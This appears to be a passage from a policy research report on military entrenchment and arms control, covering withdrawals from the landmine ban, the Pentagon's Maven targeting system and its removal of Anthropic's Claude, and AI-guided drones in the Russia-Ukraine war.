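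Opponents of the withdrawals doubt that mines would help much. ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) notes that in 2003 the forces invading Iraq broke through the minefields around Baghdad within hours. But Iraq's army was collapsing, and even supporters of mines say minefields need troops and guns to cover them. In The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026), the campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, suggests that governments want to show voters they are doing something, and asks how mines could protect anyone from drones. In *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), the ICRC lawyers Droege and Brehm worry more about the precedent, and see the challenges to the ban as part of a wider threat to the laws of war.

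Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. In its draft law, Ukraine argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since Ukraine had joined when it could still rely on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty has no provision for suspension and was meant to apply in war. The campaign has the stronger legal case, but Ukraine has still made and used new mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped by drones.

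American policy on landmines has changed with almost every president. In 2014 Barack Obama barred the use of antipersonnel mines outside Korea. Donald Trump cancelled that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but then broke his own policy by shipping mines to Ukraine. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration lifted the limits again in 2025. The *Landmine Monitor 2026* cites images suggesting that American aircraft scattered Gator mines in Iran in March 2026, though the images appear to show anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover.

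Mine production is therefore returning faster than the doctrine for using mines. Poland could begin its purchases before the end of 2026, and its officials have talked of mining the borders and exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The other governments have mostly said they want to keep their options open. An army that wants to use mines again will have to train engineers, plan minefields and find troops to watch them. Finland has a head start because it kept more than 12,000 mines for training, as the treaty allowed.

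### Who could afford to give up mines

Many states gave up landmines after their armies had owned them and taught soldiers to use them for decades, so wide deployment does not rule out a ban. But the states that gave them up were mostly those that expected to need them least. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments felt they were giving up weapons they "weren't using anyway".

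Finland is the most informative exception. Its defence ministry called antipersonnel mines essential in 1995, and the country did not join the treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines, and its armed forces had adapted by 2022. This partly fits the entrenchment claim, since a force that relied on the weapon resisted for years and stopped once it had reorganised. But in 2025 the government decided to leave the treaty, and it now plans to make about as many mines as it destroyed. Removing mines from the army's plans did not prevent their return once leaders thought them useful again.

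The Ottawa process made a strict ban on anti-personnel mines possible by going ahead without the largest military powers, but their absence also made the ban easier for states on Russia's border to abandon. Russia never joined, so the treaty did not restrain the army that Finland and Poland feared most. Both countries had humanitarian and diplomatic reasons to belong, but these could outweigh the military disadvantage only while it seemed small.

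Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. It had hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and later led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have meant repudiating its own policy. Lebanon even joined during a conflict.

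## AI in the US armed forces: the Maven system and the removal of Claude

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a permanent part of the armed forces. Maven is AI-based software that commanders use to find targets and arrange strikes on them. The same day, the Pentagon ordered senior leaders to remove Claude, a language model that many Maven users relied on, from all its systems within 180 days. The United States had been at war with Iran for nine days, and its forces were using both Maven and Claude.

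Governments rarely order their forces to stop using a working system during a war, and the outcome of this case gives some idea of how hard AI is to remove once people depend on it. The case cannot show how entrenchment affects negotiations between states, because no treaty limits Maven or Claude.

### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to video from surveillance drones. Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and is now the Pentagon's AI chief, has explained that analysts who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. Software that picked out vehicles and people would show them where to look. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir, an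 American data analysis company, took over and built a much larger system.

From about 2022 the Pentagon divided the work among several offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, made its part a program of record in 2023 under the name Maven. Feinberg's memo concerns the Maven Smart System, the platform supplied by Palantir that most people now call "Maven". American forces used it during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and to give Ukraine target coordinates in 2022, and NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

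The platform can draw on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and shows the data on shared maps. Over the years Palantir added tools that track targets and recommend weapons to use against them. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that the time from spotting a target to firing at it has fallen from hours to minutes or less.

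### One target's path

Stanley publicly demonstrated the system in March 2026. Image-recognition models scan incoming images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that must not be hit. If a user agrees that a box contains something worth attacking, they click on it, which records a detection and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, and a tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests which aircraft or other weapon should attack and with which munition. The user picks an option and sends it on for action. After the strike, users can follow the result in the same system.

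A person therefore confirms the target, chooses the attack and gives the order. The demonstration did not show how long people spend on these steps in war, or how often they reject the software's suggestions. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East.

Claude and other language models worked alongside the image recognition, mainly to read large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, adds that users fed Maven's data into language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A commander might then approve a strike based on a summary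 that software had helped to write, about a target that other software had first detected.

Maven's speed makes the human role in targeting harder to judge. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps have reportedly matched the output of a targeting cell that had 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour equally, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

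The real pace in Iran was slower. Stanley said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and several headquarters shared the work. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that "a human is still in the loop."

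Maven attacks only when a person gives an order, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is harder to say whether it leaves people in control. The former official also distinguished a system that finds targets for people to review from one that commanders use to run the attack itself. The official thought Maven could, in theory, begin to move from the first use to the second once it became a program of record.

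### How deeply Maven is built in

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, at first for five combatant commands. These are the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's spending limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article puts the limit at $13 billion, but the article itself gives the lower figure.

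The number of users better indicates how far the armed forces rely on the system. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and that the number had passed 100,000 since the war began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users that spring, so officials may be counting everyone with an account. The Marine Corps had about 5,500 users in one month of the summer. In October it opened accounts to its whole force, including the reserves (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

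Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, according to remarks by Stanley reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). It is spreading from intelligence into logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of compiling them by hand, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Some allies share intelligence with the United States through Maven. To give up the system, the armed forces would have to restore or replace all of these arrangements, so each new use makes Maven harder to abandon, even if that use has nothing to do with choosing targets.

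On top of this practical dependence, Feinberg's memo would give Maven a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said the memo put Maven "in as permanent a position as a program can get", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services in one network, and the memo suggests that Maven may become central to it. The former defence official warned that if Palantir's product became the platform all the others depended on, it "would lock them in for a decade".

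Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former naval officer, thinks Maven spread so quickly because it was not yet a program of record and had very little structure. The services begin formal work on doctrine, training and upkeep only once a program has that status, so Maven had no formalised training. Posen expected established doctrine to hold new methods back, but with Maven tens of thousands of people changed how they worked first, and the doctrine is only now catching up. This may happen more easily with software than with ships or missiles, since a unit can get an account without waiting for a factory or a new post.

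The memo gave officials until 30 September 2026 to finish almost two dozen tasks. They had to move control of the system to the Pentagon's AI office and the contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it met the deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described program-of-record status as something Feinberg had ordered. The memo also let officials postpone any task that would interrupt service to the forces. The armed forces are using the system whether or not the paperwork is complete, and Congress could still cut its budget line.

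### The "AI-first" strategy

Maven's promotion was part of a wider push for military AI. In a memo of 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes seven "pace-setting projects".

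Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to try new tactics, Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders from planning to execution, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. In intelligence, Open Arsenal aims to turn information about an enemy into a new weapon within hours instead of years, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The other two cover general office work. GenAI.mil offers commercial language models to about three million staff, and Enterprise Agents is to produce a guide to building AI agents.

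According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), each project has one leader who reports progress monthly, and the first demonstrations were due in July 2026. The memo also calls for new models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying AI. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any testing or certification rule not set by statute. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

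The instruction most likely to entrench AI requires officials to review the funding of any exercise or experiment that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomy. Officers who have planned every exercise with AI will find it much harder to plan a war without it.

The 2026 defence budget, of about $1.01 trillion, was the first to have a separate line for AI and autonomy, at $13.4 billion. Most of this was for vehicles, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels, while $1.2 billion was for supporting software. President Trump asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, but Congress had not settled the budget by early December. The proposed budget includes AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned data centres. Mazol said the Pentagon needs these data centres because it cannot train models on secret data in commercial ones.

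The Pentagon is planning new units alongside its spending on drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The command does not yet exist, although the Straits Times's *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* described it as created. A planning team hopes to propose a commander by 7 January and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can set up a command, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* casts doubt on whether Congress will pass one soon.

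The planning team also told the services to create career fields for robotics. The Army's acting secretary went further and ordered autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery and other branches, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. These would be the kind of new promotion paths that Rosen thought military change depended on. If the plans go ahead, the United States will for the first time have a large group of officers whose careers depend on autonomous weapons. A treaty signed before then would not face their opposition.

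| Project | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | In use in every combatant command |
| Program-of-record status for Maven | Ordered by 30 September; no public confirmation |
| GenAI.mil | In use, with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| The other six pace-setting projects | First demonstrations due in July 2026 |
| Army autonomous units | Ordered in October; several systems due in the field by fiscal year 2028 |
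| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned; partly working by 1 October 2027 |
| New version of Directive 3000.09 | Ordered by early September; apparently not public |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in 2012, and the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced his version in January 2023. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some types of weapon before development and again before fielding.

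On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The deadline passed in early September and no new version seems to have appeared, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one.

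Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a quick rewrite of the directive might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgment. The CSIS paper argues for widening the directive to treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover systems like Maven, even though a person gives the order to fire. A future treaty that applied only to the drone or missile would miss most of the AI that American forces used in Iran.

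### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had sought national security work earlier than its rivals. It announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and for a time Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for "all lawful purposes".

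Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that crossing either line would be contrary to American values. The Pentagon replied that the uses he feared were already prohibited. It also argued that the definitions of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons had many grey areas, and that it could not settle individual cases with a private company. It said that its own procedures should govern how it uses a tool it has bought, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

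The Pentagon had a reasonable point that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, agrees. A commander would not want to learn during an operation that a supplier reads the term more broadly than he does. But the claim that such weapons were already prohibited was weak, because Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. The department can also rewrite the directive, as the president told it to do a few months later, so a company that wanted a lasting limit had some reason to ask for it in a contract.

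The Pentagon said it did not need the two uses that Anthropic wanted to exclude, so by its own account accepting the limits would not have required it to give up any existing unit, plan or system. Embedded AI therefore does not explain its refusal. Its stated objection was to letting a company decide, and it may also have wanted to keep its options open, as Nixon did with multiple warheads before the Air Force had deployed any. The United States also opposes binding rules in the treaty talks, but the two cases are not closely comparable, because a contract with an American company restrains only the American side, while a treaty would offer some restraint by rivals in return.

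On 27 February 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to back down, Trump told the whole federal government to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with it, as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal designation on 5 March was narrower. It barred contractors from using Claude in their military work but not in other business, according to Amodei's statement in The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. Until then the US government had mostly used such measures against foreign companies like Huawei. Anthropic sued in two courts, alleging that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

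### Taking Claude out

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the removal order. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare as well as ordinary office software. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Any office that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

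The Pentagon now regarded Claude as a danger to its systems but was still using it in the war against Iran. Stanley said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Several of the staff, former officials and contractors whom Reuters interviewed for an article in Military Times said they were reluctant to comply with the order to stop using Claude. One contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. A technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change while they kept building automated workflows with Claude. The information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the company and the government would settle. Others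 obeyed because, in one official's words, "no one wants to end their career over this".

Their reasons concerned both Claude's military value and the work of switching. Some users called Claude the best model or said that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. Developers objected to losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and would have objected even if the model had been mediocre. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of its software, because some of Maven's prompts and workflows had been made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

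Replacement systems also needed approval to run on classified networks. Joe Saunders, the head of a software security company that works for the government, estimated that this could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. If Saunders had been right, the Pentagon would have needed until at least the spring of 2027.

It finished sooner than that, though exactly when is unclear. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago". The rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

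Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account. They said the Pentagon had still been using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. When the BBC asked about this, the Pentagon replied on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael had reason to make the change sound easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who specialise in AI and may have preferred Claude. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had installed other models in Maven by the summer and some users had kept running their old workflows alongside them.

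Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to the wider federal restrictions. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its systems and contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Ten days later the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. The ruling may have discouraged officials who had been waiting for a reprieve. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to hear the case. Trump had also begun to praise Amodei, whom he met twice in the week before the Pentagon's statement.

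The removal took a little over seven months from Hegseth's announcement, ending about a month after the 180-day deadline and well before Saunders's estimate. Either people who knew the systems had exaggerated the difficulty, or the Pentagon had shortened the approval process, as its January strategy allowed. If it did so by testing the new models less, the switch added risk that outsiders cannot easily measure. By contrast, Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove.

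### Replacing a product and giving up a function

The armed forces kept using AI to read intelligence and find targets throughout those seven months. They replaced Claude with other companies' models, and the number of Maven users doubled during the year. The work had also expanded after Google, another supplier with objections to it, left in 2018.

The table compares what the armed forces would have to do to remove different parts of the system.

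| Part removed | What would take its place | Evidence of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Another company's language model | Little over seven months, in wartime |
| Palantir's platform | Another platform, or the older systems that it displaced | A former official's fear of a decade's lock-in if it becomes the central platform |
| AI-assisted targeting | Many more analysts, or fewer and slower strikes | About 20 people now reportedly match the output of 2,000 |

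The last row matters most for arms control, because a ban on AI in targeting would remove the function regardless of which company supplied it. The comparison with the 2,000-person cell is rough, since it involves different wars and is made by people who want to promote the system. But even if the true ratio were ten to one instead of a hundred to one, a force that gave up the function would have to find and train many people or accept a slower war. Only part of that burden would come from the switch itself, and the rest would continue afterward.

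The Pentagon is also trying to make models easier to replace. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on only one model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The January strategy calls for modular designs and for new models within 30 days of release, which would be impossible if certifying each change took a year. If this works, the armed forces will depend less on any one company, but at least as much on AI as they do now. A future supplier that objects to some use of its model will have less influence than Anthropic had, because the Pentagon could switch to a competitor more quickly.

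NSPM-11 further reduces suppliers' influence. Contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also forbids unauthorised surveillance, which covers part of what Anthropic had asked for, but it leaves the government to judge its own compliance.

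A limit on use could leave most of Maven in place. If states agreed that a person must approve every strike, American forces could keep the image recognition, the shared maps and the weapon recommendations, and the Pentagon says they already meet this condition. A rule that set a minimum time for each approval, or required the person to look at the original images, would be harder to meet. At 340 targets a day, reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 170 hours of work daily, which about 21 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The American armed forces could easily supply that many people, but the delay might let some moving targets escape.

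Entrenchment also did not protect Claude from determined leaders. Hegseth imposed the disruption of the change on his own forces at the start of a war and got nothing from any rival in return. He could do so because good substitutes were available. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and Google and xAI signed contracts too. Navies in 1922 had no comparable substitute for the battleship, and the only substitutes so far for AI-assisted targeting are older, slower methods.

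After the order in March, a few staff who had used Claude to search large data sets briefly went back to doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel. An official called the shift wasteful, but it was possible. Maven has been in wide use only since about 2024, and many of the officers who learned to plan strikes without it are probably still serving.

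## Drones and autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine

By 2026 small drones caused most of the losses in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and software steered a growing number of them in the last seconds of flight. At the Geneva conference in November 2026, Russia obstructed a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons, while Ukraine reportedly supported a binding protocol or was ready to accept one. Both countries relied heavily on drones, which suggests that heavy reliance on a weapon is not enough to make a state refuse limits on it.

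### From jamming to terminal guidance

The most common attack drones in this war are small "first-person view" drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, steers by radio and crashes the drone into the target. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with radio noise. It works best near the target, because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives 10² = 100 times stronger. A drone can also lose contact with its pilot without any jamming, when it drops behind trees or a hill.

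Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes.

One remedy for jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The cable can't be jammed and lets the pilot keep control until impact, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. Russia was the first to use such drones in large numbers, in 2024. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

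Terminal guidance is the other remedy. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio, finds a target on the screen and presses a button to lock on. According to VPK.name's *«Украина лидирует в гонке с ИИ»*, a Russian summary of a British report, the drone's computer then stores the target's outline, colour and texture. It compares each new camera frame with this stored pattern and adjusts the motors to keep the target in the centre of the picture. Near the end of the flight, it also allows for the target's speed and turns. If the radio link fails after the lock, the drone continues towards the target.

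In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state defence technology cluster, tested modules of this kind from seven companies. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle at least 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the human decision would come about 20 seconds before the explosion.

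Companies passed if they hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven did. A module that hits half the time would pass the test half the time. If every module hit 75% of the time, about six of the seven should pass. This roughly matches CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which puts the success rate at 70 to 80% with autonomous guidance and 10 to 20% without it. Raising the rate from 15% to 75% cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from almost seven to between one and two. The gain is smaller if, as RUSI estimates, 20 to 40% of drones already get through.

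### Drones that find their own targets

A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its software recognises is an autonomous weapon, but a drone with terminal guidance is not if a person has chosen the target. The best-known report of an attack by an autonomous drone rests on a single witness. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told journalists in 2026 that ten quadcopters had hunted Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier in a "Terminator" mode.

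The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then attacked anything they recognised within a set area, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which relays an article in New Scientist. The operators had no video feed and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but nobody has published a video of the attack. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to make such a claim.

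Kokhanovskyy said that the system was not more widely used because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The ministry was meanwhile promoting drones that complete attacks by themselves, so the prohibition must apply to the decision to strike and not to the steering. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment makes the same distinction in 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, saying that his unit's drones lock onto targets, track them and steer the last few metres, but do not choose the targets.

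In some other uses, it is less clear whether a person or the software chooses the target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. Another says that software helps to select targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supplies that Ukrainian units publish. Even the September test is ambiguous. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) says that the drone had to lock onto the vehicle "independently", which could mean that the software chose it, although the test range had only one moving vehicle. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and its forces often call any unmanned system "autonomous".

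In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone called the V2U. It said the drone could search for and select targets itself, using an Nvidia computing module on a Chinese-made board. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was able to do, but not how its crew used it.

Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks that used AI terminal guidance or of attacks in which drones chose their own targets. Ukraine's defence ministry says that hits with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but they could still be a small minority of all hits if the initial number was very low. LB.ua reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 types of system that rely on AI or machine vision to hit targets. CSIS judged that AI was taking over particular functions but was not yet good enough for full autonomy. Terminal guidance is therefore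 in regular and growing use, while the public evidence for drones that choose their own targets consists of one unconfirmed test and some capabilities that crews may or may not use.

### Branches, purchases and points

Ukraine created a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. Robert Brovdi, its commander since June 2025, is a former grain trader who rose by leading a volunteer drone unit. His rise is an example of the new paths to promotion that Rosen described, though it was probably faster than most. Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed its own drone branch. Most Ukrainian drone crews serve in ordinary brigades, so abolishing the new branch would not remove drones from the army.

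Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, three times as many as the year before. President Putin said that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. In August 2026 President Zelensky called for Ukraine to launch 1,000 long-range drones a day at targets in Russia, up from about 300, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. These figures come from governments that want to impress enemies or donors, and most of the drones they cover have no AI.

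Both sides have also changed their training and tactics. Ukraine lengthened basic training from about a month to a month and a half in late 2024, and instructors teach recruits to hide from drones and shoot them down. Ukraine's "Drone Line" project of 2025 aimed to make a strip 10 to 15 kilometres deep in front of its positions too dangerous to cross. Russia's Rubikon centre, set up in 2024, tests tactics, trains crews and hunts Ukrainian drone pilots.

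Three estimates of the damage give similar results, although they measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Share due to drones |
|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds, RUSI, early 2025 | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | 60–70% |
| Roman Kostenko, Ukrainian member of parliament, early 2025 | Casualties on both sides | About 70% |
| President Zelensky, January 2026 | Russian targets destroyed in 2025 | Over 80% |

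Any official count favours drones because they film their hits and artillery usually does not. Drones also often finish off vehicles that mines or shells have already stopped.

Ukraine also ties units' supplies to their results. Units earn points for hits proven on video and spend them on equipment in Brave1's online shop. By late 2025, a killed soldier was worth 12 points and a destroyed tank 40. A rule that made pilots miss more often would therefore also reduce the equipment their unit could buy. But the scheme gives units a modest reason to avoid full autonomy, because they cannot prove what a drone hit if it sends back no picture, unless a second drone films the result.

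### The two governments' diplomacy

Russia opposed binding rules before it came to depend on drones. In 2017 it argued at the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons should not be restricted in advance because no working ones existed. It has since acquired a drone branch and an arms industry to supply it, and it still opposes binding rules. In 2024 it told the UN General Assembly that a resolution on autonomous weapons pursued an "unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). A year later the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the CCW's expert group, where Russia can block any decision, the best forum for the subject.

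Entrenchment may have hardened this position, but it cannot have produced it.

| Occasion | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Against | Abstained |
| UN vote on military AI, December 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Not against |
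| Geneva conference, November 2026 | Obstructed a binding mandate | Reportedly supported or would accept a protocol |

The table draws on United Nations press releases, Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) and, for the most recent vote, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

LB.ua and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), both citing The Guardian, place Ukraine among the states in Geneva that supported a protocol or would have allowed one, which are different positions. Ukraine's own statements are more cautious. In a submission to the UN on military AI, it listed among the risks the emergence of "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention" and the loss of human control over critical military processes. It also observed that no multilateral framework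 controls the spread of weapons with AI, but it did not ask for a treaty. In October 2025 Ukraine (2025) told a UN committee that it supported the CCW and agreed with the European Union's statement, but did not mention autonomous weapons. Its agreement with the EU is weak evidence that it supports a protocol, because France and Germany were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva.

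Entrenchment does not fully explain Ukraine's abstention in 2024 either. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, and none had drone forces comparable to Ukraine's. Four of the five have since left the treaty banning landmines. Fear of Russia explains this pattern better than attachment to weapons already in service.

The evidence shows that Ukraine did not obstruct binding rules and would probably have accepted some. Russia fights the same war with similar weapons, so this counts against a simple link between heavy use of such weapons and refusal to accept limits on them. But Ukraine gave up little by accepting a protocol in Geneva. Russia was certain to object, Ukraine needs the goodwill of European governments, and a rule requiring a person to choose targets would permit what Ukraine says it already does. Ukraine has also suspended the landmine treaty for the duration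 of the war, so its signature would not have guaranteed much compliance.

Ukraine's restriction on its own forces is a better test than its diplomacy, because it applies in combat and Russia offers nothing in return. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the restriction has kept his system out of general use for about two years. Ukraine may be giving up little, though. Anthony King of the University of Exeter, quoted by Glavcom, thinks human control is still more effective in combat as well as more ethical. Kokhanovskyy also says officials are discussing with companies whether to relax the restriction. If they relax it once the software improves, it will have lasted only while it put Ukraine at little military disadvantage.

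### Limits that might hold

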